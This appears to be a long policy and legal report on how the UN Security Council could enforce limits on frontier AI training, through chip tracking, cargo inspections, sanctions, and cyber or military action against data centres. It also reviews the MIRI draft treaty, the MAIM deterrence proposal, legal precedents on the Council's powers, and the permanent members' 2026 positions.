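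In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Nvidia rejected hidden controls that summer, saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). An openly declared licence check would not be secret, but a flaw in it could still let an attacker in. At the end of 2026, location checks are close to becoming law in one country, but a licence lock that several governments control is still only a design.

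Another objection, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and stop buying American ones. A Council rule for all manufacturers would remove that disadvantage, since buyers would have no untracked alternative. But China would have to accept the same rule for its own chips, and its government has opposed the American version.

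### Searching ships and aircraft

Finding chips without trackers requires physically searching cargo. The Council has required such searches before, in stages. Resolution 1874 of 2009 called upon states to search suspicious North Korean cargo in their ports, and on the high seas with the consent of the country where the ship was registered. If that country refused, it had to send the ship to a port for inspection. States had to seize any banned goods they found. In 2016, resolution 2270 required states to search all cargo to or from North Korea that passed through their territory, even without grounds for suspicion.

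The Council has been more cautious at sea. In September 2017 the United States wanted to let navies stop certain ships using "all necessary measures". It dropped this to win over China and Russia, and resolution 2375 again relied on consent. The Council had gone further against Iraq in 1990, when resolution 665 called on states with ships in the region to halt all vessels heading to or from the country and check their cargo, using whatever measures the circumstances required.

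In resolution 2292 of 2016, the Council allowed states to search ships off Libya for illegal weapons without the flag state's consent, as long as they had made a good-faith effort to get it. In November 2020, German soldiers on a European Union mission boarded a Turkish freighter under these rules after Turkey had not replied to their request. When Turkey objected, they stopped the search and left. Their governments evidently did not want a dispute with an ally over one ship, even with the Council's authorisation.

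AI chips are more likely to travel by air, so airports would matter much more than navies. A server with eight chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so servers for all 60,000 would weigh a little under 1,000 tonnes and fit into about nine large cargo planes. Resolution 2270 also offers a model for this, because it requires states to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to any aircraft they have reasonable grounds to think is carrying banned goods, unless it lands for inspection.

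Inspections stop only new supplies of chips. They delay other people's cargo, but they are one of the safer measures because officials can correct a mistake by returning the goods. A mistake mainly harms the buyer, because chips held in a customs warehouse for a year are no longer among the best.

### Where sanctions end and force begins

All of these measures except forced boarding fall fairly clearly under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which gives the Council the power to impose sanctions. That includes letting a licence expire, at least if the buyer knew about the licence when it bought the chip. Bombing a data centre clearly needs authorisation under Article 42.

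Cyber sabotage falls between the two. Blocking a site's network connections for a week looks like the interruption of communications that Article 41 mentions. An operation that wrecked the cooling and ruined the chips would have much the same result as a bomb. The best-known example of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it amounted to an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force.

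Erasing the weights of a half-trained model is harder to classify. It causes no physical damage or injury, but the owner might lose work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would not count as force if the test is physical damage, but it could if the test is the scale of the loss. Governments have not settled the question, and states with strong cyber agencies have little reason to settle it quickly.

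The Council could avoid most of this argument through the wording of its resolution. When it authorises force, it rarely cites Article 42. It normally says it is acting under Chapter VII and permits "all necessary measures", a phrase that could also cover cyber operations. When members want to rule out force, they cite Article 41 alone, as in resolution 1737 on Iran. An AI resolution could also list what it permits, for example operations that disable computers at a named site without endangering life.

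The choice of article also affects which states have to act. Every state must carry out sanctions under Article 41. For the use of force, states were meant to place troops at the Council's disposal through agreements under Article 43, but no state has ever made one. The Council therefore permits willing states to use force but cannot in practice compel any state to do so, and a state that did not want to sabotage a data centre could stay out.

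### What a permission to strike might look like

The clearest precedent is resolution 678, which the Council adopted on 29 November 1990 with twelve votes in favour, Cuba and Yemen against, and China abstaining. It allowed states working with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn from Kuwait by 15 January 1991. But that deadline was 47 days away, about as long as the closed data centre needs to complete a forbidden run.

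Russia and China have been wary of open-ended authorisations of force since the 2011 intervention in Libya. In resolution 1973 of March that year, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded any foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO's air campaign lasted until rebels had overthrown the government and killed Muammar Gaddafi, and Russia and China said that NATO had gone well beyond the mandate.

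They might accept a narrower text for AI, although this is far from certain. It could name the site, require a warning so that staff can leave, end the permission once inspectors confirm that the chips are off, and expire after 30 days unless the Council renews it.

Even a precise strike may achieve less than it appears to. Suppose aircraft destroy the closed data centre on day 40 of its 48-day training run. If the operator has kept a recent copy of the partly trained weights elsewhere, it could finish the last eight days of work in about 100 days on 5,000 hidden chips. After a strike on day five, the same chips would need more than 500 days. States would therefore gain most from striking early, when the evidence is weakest.

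An attack on a data centre would do damage beyond the AI programme. It could kill people who work there, and if the site also runs ordinary cloud services, banks and hospitals could lose theirs. Attackers could cut the power supply instead of striking the building, but homes on the same network might also lose power, and replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. If the site belonged to a nuclear-armed state, the risk of retaliation would outweigh all these concerns, and few governments would consider a strike.

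### A draft treaty with its own right to strike

A November 2025 draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would allow force without the Council's approval, though no government has adopted it. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). The draft treaty sets out a procedure for using such force.

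Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those of 10^22 or more. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place outside monitored buildings. At the speeds in the earlier example, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

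The closed data centre, by contrast, would pass the upper threshold in about 12 hours. No procedure for sanctions or force can respond in time. The draft therefore depends on inspectors already being at every large site, and uses enforcement against states that throw them out or never let them in. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave little time to respond. Scrapping the world's AI chips would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade, but they chose to let existing chips keep running existing models because people benefit from those models. They also estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so the draft also restricts some research.

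Enforcement of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It* starts with diplomacy and sanctions. Article XII then allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards ASI in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first, except in emergencies.

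The acting state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, reviews each action.

The legal basis is the draft's weakest part. It relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and its makers may intend none. The draft justifies its reading on the grounds that ASI anywhere would endanger everyone, and could do so too fast for anyone to wait. That is an argument for changing the law, and few governments currently read Article 51 that way. The parties could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory,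 though lawyers disagree even about that. They cannot consent for a state that never joined, and under Article 103 of the Charter, duties under the Charter take priority over those under any other treaty.

The Council could supply the missing authority, but Article XII requires only that a state appeal to it, and a state whose appeal failed could still act. That state would also judge the evidence itself, and any review would come later. After the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003, many governments would want the review to come first. The United States or China also seems very unlikely to accept a strike on its own data centre as unprovocative because a treaty requires it to.

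Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist and propose building it up in stages. They think strong inspections and determined enforcement could keep a rogue state from succeeding. If so, states would rarely need to use the right to strike, but the scheme would depend on inspections that suspicious governments have not yet accepted.

### Deterrence by sabotage

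Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a deterrent that relies on neither a treaty nor the Council. They expect a state that fears a rival's superintelligence to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, no state races for superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

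Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They want states to discuss these measures in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next.

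Critics have mostly focused on the risk of escalation. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threats "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that bad intelligence makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. Their point about the race is fair, but a doctrine under which governments prepare sabotage and regard it as justified could also make them quicker to use it on a mistaken report.

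A second dispute is about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis of MIRI fears it could take only days or weeks, too short for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also think a threat can work without an exact threshold, and give the example of American generals who have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive. Such a vague threat may deter a government from doing something it knows to be extreme, but it is less helpful to a company trying to work out whether the ordinary research it has planned will count as a recursion.

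The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat gives states a reason to stop, since a state would lose its programme either by obeying or by racing and being attacked, and so might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. Wildeford also criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report his objection that states could not be sure who had carried out an attack or retaliate reliably. They reply that MAIM works by stopping the project, whoever carries out the attack, and does not depend on retaliation.

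Better protection of data centres may be the more serious problem in the long run. Sabotage is possible today because data centres are hard to hide and security at many AI companies is poor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cyber defence could rule out covert options and leave states with only missiles to threaten with, which it considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying their sites in ways that look like an escalation, but companies need the same security to prevent theft.

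Hendrycks and Khoja expect legal norms to change as governments understand the danger. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so a declared threat to bomb a data centre would be hard to defend legally even before anyone carried it out. Covert sabotage is easier to deny but no more lawful. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements, and the Council could help by passing a resolution that makes clear to every government which activity would bring a response.

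### The strikes on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, so that campaign is the closest real test of the idea. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later the United States hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, using its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on underground enrichment halls. The Council had authorised neither attack. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many lawyers rejected this claim because Iran had no nuclear weapon and so was not about to attack with one.

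Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Trump said the sites were obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was up to two years. The head of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Without inspectors at the bombed sites, nobody could confirm which estimate was right.

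A wider war began in February 2026, and a June agreement between the United States and Iran collapsed within weeks (Al-Jbori, 2026, *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*). By late July Iran was again restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and the United States had reimposed a naval blockade. The Council met repeatedly but made no finding about the strikes that began the wider war.

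The Council had reacted differently in 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and also claimed self-defence. In resolution 487 all fifteen members, including the United States, condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Al-Jbori argues that each crisis the Council fails to deal with makes the next unilateral action easier to justify. A government planning to hit an AI data centre would certainly cite Iran, but it could not call that a clear success. Osirak is not an encouraging precedent either, since Iraq then expanded a secret uranium programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war.

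Iran was also an easier target in one respect. Inspectors had visited its declared sites for years and measured its enriched uranium, so after the strikes they at least knew how many kilograms they were looking for. After a strike on the closed data centre, inspectors wouldn't know how many copies of the weights to look for, because the operator could have made any number of them.

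## Legal limits on the Council

The Council can lawfully order or permit many things that no state may do alone. If it had authorised the 2025 strikes on Iran, for example, many of the lawyers who objected to the strikes would have had a much weaker case. No court has ever annulled a Council resolution, but most lawyers think there are things the Council may not do even if all fifteen members vote for them.

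### Purposes, principles and domestic affairs

Article 24(2) of the United Nations Charter requires the Council to act "in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations". The first purpose listed in Article 1 is to keep the peace through "effective collective measures" against threats, and others include respect for human rights and cooperation on economic problems. These aims can conflict, so if a government objects that an AI embargo harms economic cooperation, the embargo's supporters will reply that it protects the peace.

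The wording of Article 1 also favours the Council. It requires the UN to settle disputes peacefully "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law", but does not attach that condition to collective measures. Some smaller states tried to extend the condition to collective measures at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, but failed. On the usual reading, the Council may therefore override some ordinary legal rights, such as a right under a trade agreement to buy chips, while it deals with a threat.

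Article 2(7) bars the UN from interfering in a state's domestic affairs, except through "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII. A Chapter VI investigation is not an enforcement measure, and lawyers disagree about whether a provisional demand under Article 40 is one. A government could therefore object slightly more strongly at the start of a case than later. But the objection would be weak if the government had joined the AI treaty, because an activity is no longer a purely domestic matter once a state has promised other states to limit it.

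Some scholars deny that the law limits the Council's enforcement powers. De la Serna Galván cites this view but argues that the Charter's purposes and the most basic rules of international law bind the Council. She adds that Article 41's open-ended list of sanctions does not make every peaceful measure lawful, and mentions good faith and abuse of rights as possible limits. Under such limits, members who imposed an AI embargo just to shut out a commercial rival would be abusing their power, though the rival would have trouble proving the motive.

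### Charter duties and peremptory norms

Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, a state's Charter duties, including the duty to carry out Council decisions, "shall prevail" over its other treaties. A binding embargo therefore overrides a treaty promise to supply chips. The other treaty stays in force, but the state must not perform the part that conflicts with the embargo. The rule would help a government whose investment treaties let foreign investors claim compensation for blocked deals. Article 103 does not mention private contracts, which is one reason resolutions protect companies from lawsuits in a separate clause.

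Peremptory norms are rules so basic that states cannot agree to set them aside. Lawyers usually include the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression, and the basic rules of the laws of war. In 1993 Bosnia argued before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, that a Council arms embargo was stopping it from defending itself against genocide. Judge Elihu Lauterpacht wrote in a separate opinion that Article 103 could not place a resolution above a peremptory norm. The Court did not decide the point. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took the same view as Lauterpacht, although some permanent members of the Council objected.

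A chip embargo would rarely conflict with these norms, but an attack could. Even if the Council authorised "all necessary measures" against the closed data centre, the attackers would still have to obey the laws of war. They could not, for example, deliberately target the hospitals that share its power supply.

### Trade law

The main exporters of AI chips and chip-making tools belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules normally forbid export bans. But Article XXI(c) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's agreement on goods, lets members take any action to meet their obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain similar exceptions, which would cover cloud access and software licences.

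These exceptions cover only actions that the Council obliges states to take. A government that banned more than the Council had ordered, or acted only on a recommendation, would need another defence. Supplier states that suspended export licences before the Council voted would also need one. They could rely on Article XXI(b), which protects a member's "essential security interests" in certain situations, including emergencies in international relations and the supply of goods to a military establishment. In the example, the government told inspectors that its data centre was a military site, which would support the suppliers' defence.

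Trade law is unlikely to stop an AI embargo, even one that supplier states impose without the Council. The United States maintains that each government can judge its own security interests. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods from Ukraine. It checked for itself whether an emergency existed and found that one did. In December 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and China filed a complaint about American export controls on chips. But a member that loses can block a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

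### Namibia and Lockerbie

In 1966 the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate to govern Namibia, but South Africa stayed. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and asked the ICJ what this meant for other states. South Africa argued that the UN resolutions were invalid. In its 1971 opinion the Court said it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN bodies, but it examined South Africa's objections anyway because its answer depended on them. It rejected them and concluded that South Africa had to leave and that UN members had to treat its presence as illegal.

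After considering the wording, the debates and the Charter articles behind it, the Court held that one paragraph was binding even though it began with "calls upon". Diplomats who want an AI resolution to contain only advice should therefore say so explicitly. The judges also warned that isolating South Africa must not deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation, and gave the registration of births, deaths and marriages as an example. But the opinion was advisory, and because the Court upheld the resolutions, it did not have to explain what happens when one is unlawful.

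In the Lockerbie case, a treaty conflicted directly with a Council resolution. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects, but Libya replied that the Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft allowed it to prosecute them itself. In March 1992 Libya asked the ICJ for an interim order to stop the two governments from forcing it to surrender the men. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed an air and arms embargo.

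On 14 April the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It held that all the parties had to carry out the resolution and that, at first sight, this duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention under Article 103. It expressly left open the resolution's final legal effect. In 1998 the Court decided that it could hear the full case, but the parties withdrew it in 2003 after a settlement, so the judges never ruled on whether the Council had acted lawfully. If an AI treaty guaranteed access to civilian technology, the Council could likewise vote to override that guarantee while a government's case to enforce it was still before the Court.

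### A tribunal rules on its own creation

The Council created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. The first defendant to stand trial there, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The trial judges declined to review the Council's decision. In October 1995 the appeals judges held that they could review it, because they had to decide whether they had jurisdiction over Tadić. They wrote that the Charter does not treat the Council as "unbound by law", and that even a finding of a threat to the peace must stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

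Tadić still lost, because the judges held that a tribunal was a lawful measure under Article 41, although the article does not mention courts, and that this one guaranteed a fair trial. On the same reasoning, the Council could probably set up an AI inspectorate or a body to license chips. However, the judges had an obvious interest in upholding their own tribunal. They also claimed only the power to decide on their own jurisdiction, and did not suggest that other courts could review resolutions in general.

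### Kadi and Al-Dulimi

European courts have gone further by reviewing the laws that put UN listings into effect. In October 2001 the Council's committee on Al-Qaida and the Taliban listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union (EU) froze his assets without showing him any evidence. The lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it could test the freeze only against peremptory norms, and found no breach.

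The EU's highest court overturned that judgment on 3 September 2008. It held that the EU regulation had to respect fundamental rights, whatever its origin. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because he had had no chance to defend himself, and gave the EU up to three months to fix the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze.

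Kadi won again on 18 July 2013, by which time the UN committee had already removed his name. The court now required the EU to show that at least one reason for the listing had a sufficiently solid factual basis. Judges could examine secret evidence and decide whether security justified withholding it from him. If the authorities would not produce it, the court would judge the case without it. One allegation was too vague. Kadi had answered the others in detail, and the EU had no evidence to rebut him. The court was reviewing EU law in both judgments, so it did not rule on whether the UN listing itself was valid.

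The European Court of Human Rights avoided a conflict with the Council in the case of Khalaf Al-Dulimi. According to the Council, he had managed money for Saddam Hussein's intelligence services. In resolution 1483 of 2003, the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of listed Iraqi officials and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. Swiss courts checked that Al-Dulimi and his company were on the list and refused to consider anything else.

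In June 2016 the human rights court found, by 15 votes to two, that Switzerland had violated their right to a court. The judges presumed that the Council did not intend states to violate human rights. Nothing in the resolution expressly excluded judicial review, so the Swiss courts could have checked that the listing was not arbitrary without disobeying the Council. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Article 103 overrides the right to a court. The court would face that question if a future resolution expressly barred courts from reviewing its list.

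### The Ombudsperson and the Focal Point

The UN had not planned for such lawsuits when the Council began to list individuals in 2000. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) quotes a senior UN official as saying that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". In 2006 the Council created a contact office, the Focal Point, which passed requests for removal from sanctions lists to the sanctions committees without judging them. In 2009, after the first Kadi judgment, the Council added an independent Ombudsperson, but only for the terrorism list that had produced most of the lawsuits.

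The Ombudsperson studies a request, talks to the listed person and makes a recommendation. If the recommendation is to remove the name, it comes off the list unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Council. As of early 2025 nobody had overturned such a recommendation. By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases this way, and 71 of the requests had succeeded (United Nations, 2024). The office is less independent than a court. In a 2023 speech, the Ombudsperson complained of having no authority over the office's own staff (United Nations, 2023).

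Biersteker and van den Herik counted 51 court challenges to UN listings since 2000. All 17 since 2017 came from people and companies without access to the Ombudsperson, and Biersteker and van den Herik see this as a sign that the office works. There may also have been no challenges from those with access because the terrorism list, which the Ombudsperson covers, has hardly grown. In February 2026 France complained that the list's committee had added only one name in three years, according to Security Council Report (2026).

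Some permanent members have opposed extending the Ombudsperson to all lists, as Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024) notes. Instead, in July 2024 the Council gave the Focal Point more to do. The new procedure, set out by the UN Security Council (2024), has three stages:

1. The Focal Point spends up to four months collecting information from governments and UN experts.
2. It then has two months to question the listed person or company and write a confidential report, which may not include a recommendation.
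3. If no committee member or state concerned proposes removal within the next two months, the request fails automatically.

The process takes about eight months, or a year if the Focal Point extends the first two stages by two months each. Switzerland regretted that the committee would not have to decide on every request, according to the UN record of the vote.

| | Ombudsperson | Focal Point under the 2024 rules |
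|---|---|---|
| Lists covered | Islamic State and Al-Qaida | All others |
| Listings in 2024 | 344 | 520 |
| Can recommend removal? | Yes | No |
| If committee members disagree | A recommended removal normally goes ahead | The name stays on the list |
| Position | Mandate runs to June 2027 | Still vacant in December 2025 |

The new procedure begins only when the Secretary-General appoints someone to run it, according to the United Nations website. The Council asked for the appointment within three months. More than 16 months later the post was still empty, according to the *Joint Statement* (2025) from the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations. In it, eleven European states warned that court rulings might leave governments legally unable to carry out UN listings.

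### A developer that wants to see the evidence

Suppose the Council lists the company that runs the closed data centre, mainly because of training logs that an intelligence agency stole. The company denies the allegations and asks to see the logs. Unless the Council decided otherwise, the case would go to the Focal Point, not the Ombudsperson. The company could answer questions but would have no right to see the evidence. If the committee refused to remove the company from the list, the company could receive an edited version of the report, and perhaps no reasons for the refusal.

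Under the new rules, a listed company's home government could force the committee to make a decision by proposing removal, because the state where a company is incorporated counts as a state concerned. But if the state that proposed the listing sat on the committee, it could still block the removal on its own.

If the company had assets in Europe, it could sue in an EU court, where it would have a much better chance. Iranian banks and North Korea's state insurance company have sued there. Under the Kadi judgments, the EU would have to ask the committee for evidence and then show it to the judges. The judges could read the logs in private and let the company see a summary. The summary might give the dates of the alleged run and the number of operations, so the company could answer with its own records. If the intelligence agency refused to release the logs to the court, the EU would probably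 lose and have to unfreeze the assets.

The UN listing would remain in force, and states outside the EU would still have to enforce it. In April 2021 an EU court annulled the EU's travel restrictions on Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler. The UN travel ban on her remained until the Libya sanctions committee lifted it in October 2023, and the UN asset freeze stayed in place after that. The developer could likewise regain access to its European bank accounts while its accounts in Asia stayed frozen.

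The company would also remain unable to buy chips in Europe if the chip ban covered the whole country or programme. Courts require evidence specific to a company when a government freezes its assets, but give governments much more freedom over general export bans. Drafters should therefore not make the chip ban depend on the company's listing.

### Hospitals and orders without an end date

If an embargo cut off the computing power that hospitals use to read scans, the hospitals' lawyers could cite the human rights purposes in Article 1 of the UN Charter. They could also cite the ICJ's 1971 Namibia opinion, which warned that refusing to recognise South Africa's rule there should not deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation. But the Charter does not expressly require sanctions to spare hospitals, and peremptory norms, the rules of international law that no state may set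 aside, would help only in an extreme case, such as a plan to destroy a population.

If the text did not mention medical use, a European court could interpret it the way the human rights judges did in Al-Dulimi's case. It could presume that the Council did not intend to harm patients, and so could allow the sale. An express ban on medical sales would rule this out. The court might then annul the European law implementing the ban, perhaps in a case brought by a cloud provider, but it could not order an American or Asian provider to serve the hospital. The hospital would struggle to sue in Europe, because human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's jurisdiction.

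The Charter sets no time limit on sanctions either. Under Article 39 they must serve to "maintain or restore" peace, so a targeted government could argue that an order lapses once the danger has passed. But the Council decides whether it has, and the government would ignore the order at its own risk.

How long a sanction has lasted may matter more to a court hearing an individual's case. In 2010 the lower EU court observed that Kadi's assets had been frozen for almost ten years, a substantial part of a human life, and questioned whether the freeze was still preventive or had become a punishment. An engineer on a sanctions list could use this argument, especially since Biersteker and van den Herik found that none of the UN's delisting procedures guarantees a regular review. A government that wanted an old compute limit raised could not use it, because the limit would not freeze anyone's personal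 property. Drafters of a resolution could protect both the engineer and the government by requiring reviews at fixed dates.

### Development and refusal

Poorer states might object that a ban on large training runs denies them a technology that richer countries have already used to get ahead. They could cite Article 55 of the Charter, which commits the UN to promoting "higher standards of living", and the sovereign equality of states in Article 2(1). These arguments have moral force, particularly if the ban let countries with powerful models keep them, but they are legally weak because Article 55 gives no state a right to a particular technology.

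No court could strike down the ban. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on it, and the permanent members could not veto the request. The Court might find a discriminatory ban inconsistent with the UN Charter. The Council would not have to repeal the ban, but many governments would treat such a finding as permission to ignore it.

A government could also refuse to carry out the order. Article 25 gives it an argument, because members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Some lawyers conclude from this phrase that a decision outside the Charter binds no one. Others read it as describing how states must carry out decisions, and object that binding orders would mean little if each state could judge for itself whether they were lawful. In a 1962 opinion on UN spending, the ICJ presumed that UN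 action serving the organisation's purposes is within its powers, so a refusing state would have to show why the order was unlawful.

African states put pressure on the Council over Lockerbie by threatening not to comply with its sanctions on Libya. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity argued that the sanctions violated the Charter, and announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments agreed to a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. The embargo was about to lose much of its support, though they also had other reasons to compromise, including pressure from victims' families.

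China and Russia do not consider themselves bound by the restored sanctions on Iran, according to Security Council Report. No court has settled the dispute, so their companies can trade with Iran without breaking the law as their own governments interpret it. If the government of a major chip exporter took the same position on an AI embargo, its companies could keep supplying the target even if courts in other countries upheld the ban.

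## The veto and the ways round it

Any government can refuse to carry out a Council order and dispute its legality afterwards, but a permanent member can usually stop the Council from adopting the order. Iraq, Iran and North Korea had no veto when the Council imposed sanctions on them. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) calls the United States and China the two dominant players in AI development, and both have a veto. The two states best able to break a limit on training runs can therefore each block any Council response, whether to their own violations or to those of their partners.

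### Why an accused state can vote

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The drafters deliberately did not extend this duty to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. In 1944 the Soviet Union wanted the great powers to vote on everything, including their own disputes, while Britain and the United States wanted parties to a dispute to abstain. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin compromised at Yalta in February 1945. A great power would not vote on proposals for settling its own dispute, but it could veto sanctions or force against itself, because none of the three countries would have joined an organisation that could order a war against it.

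The compromise gives other members a limited way round a permanent member's veto. An investigation under Article 34 falls under Chapter VI, so if the closed data centre were in a permanent member's territory, other members could propose an investigation and insist that the accused abstain. The duty to abstain applies only to disputes, so the accused would probably reply that this was a "situation". The Council has no agreed way to settle that argument, and members have seldom observed the duty since the 1960s.

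Russia's invasion of Ukraine was about as clear a case as the Council is likely to get. Before the vote on 25 February 2022, the sponsors of a draft resolution deploring the invasion took out its reference to Chapter VII. Russia vetoed it anyway. Norway's ambassador said that Russia, as a party, should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto counted. Even if an accused permanent member abstained, an ally among the other four could still veto the resolution.

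### What the permanent members have told the Council

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. That December, four members, including France, issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognising both the technology's potential and its risks. None of this produced a binding decision.

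France called the briefing of 23 September 2026, at which Bengio and the heads of three AI companies spoke. The Center on International Cooperation notes that it was the first Council meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. All five permanent members set out their positions.

**France** came closest to asking for enforceable rules. Its foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) of China's state news agency, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. But France also wants a frontier model of its own, which a strict limit on training runs might rule out. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix,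 2026) reports that President Macron had called the day before the meeting for a "coalition of the independents" to pool computing power and build one jointly.

**Britain** asked for safe systems, open companies and better protection against AI accidents. Its Foreign Secretary argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. In the same week the British prime minister announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, so Britain would probably hesitate to support a measure that Washington opposed. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since 1989.

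**The United States** rejected the idea of international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that fast progress was no reason to pause and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He also said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Kratsios had taken the same position at the 2025 meeting, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approvingly recorded. The previous administration was friendlier to the UN. In December 2024 the British diplomat Kariuki thanked the Americans for their leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (*AI presents significant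 opportunities to support international peace and security*). American policy could therefore change again after an election.

**China** supports a central role for the UN but objects to technology barriers. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and services, and criticised exclusive blocs that force others to take sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and human control over final decisions in military uses. Fu had made a similar objection to barriers in December 2024, when he told the Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", as quoted in China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

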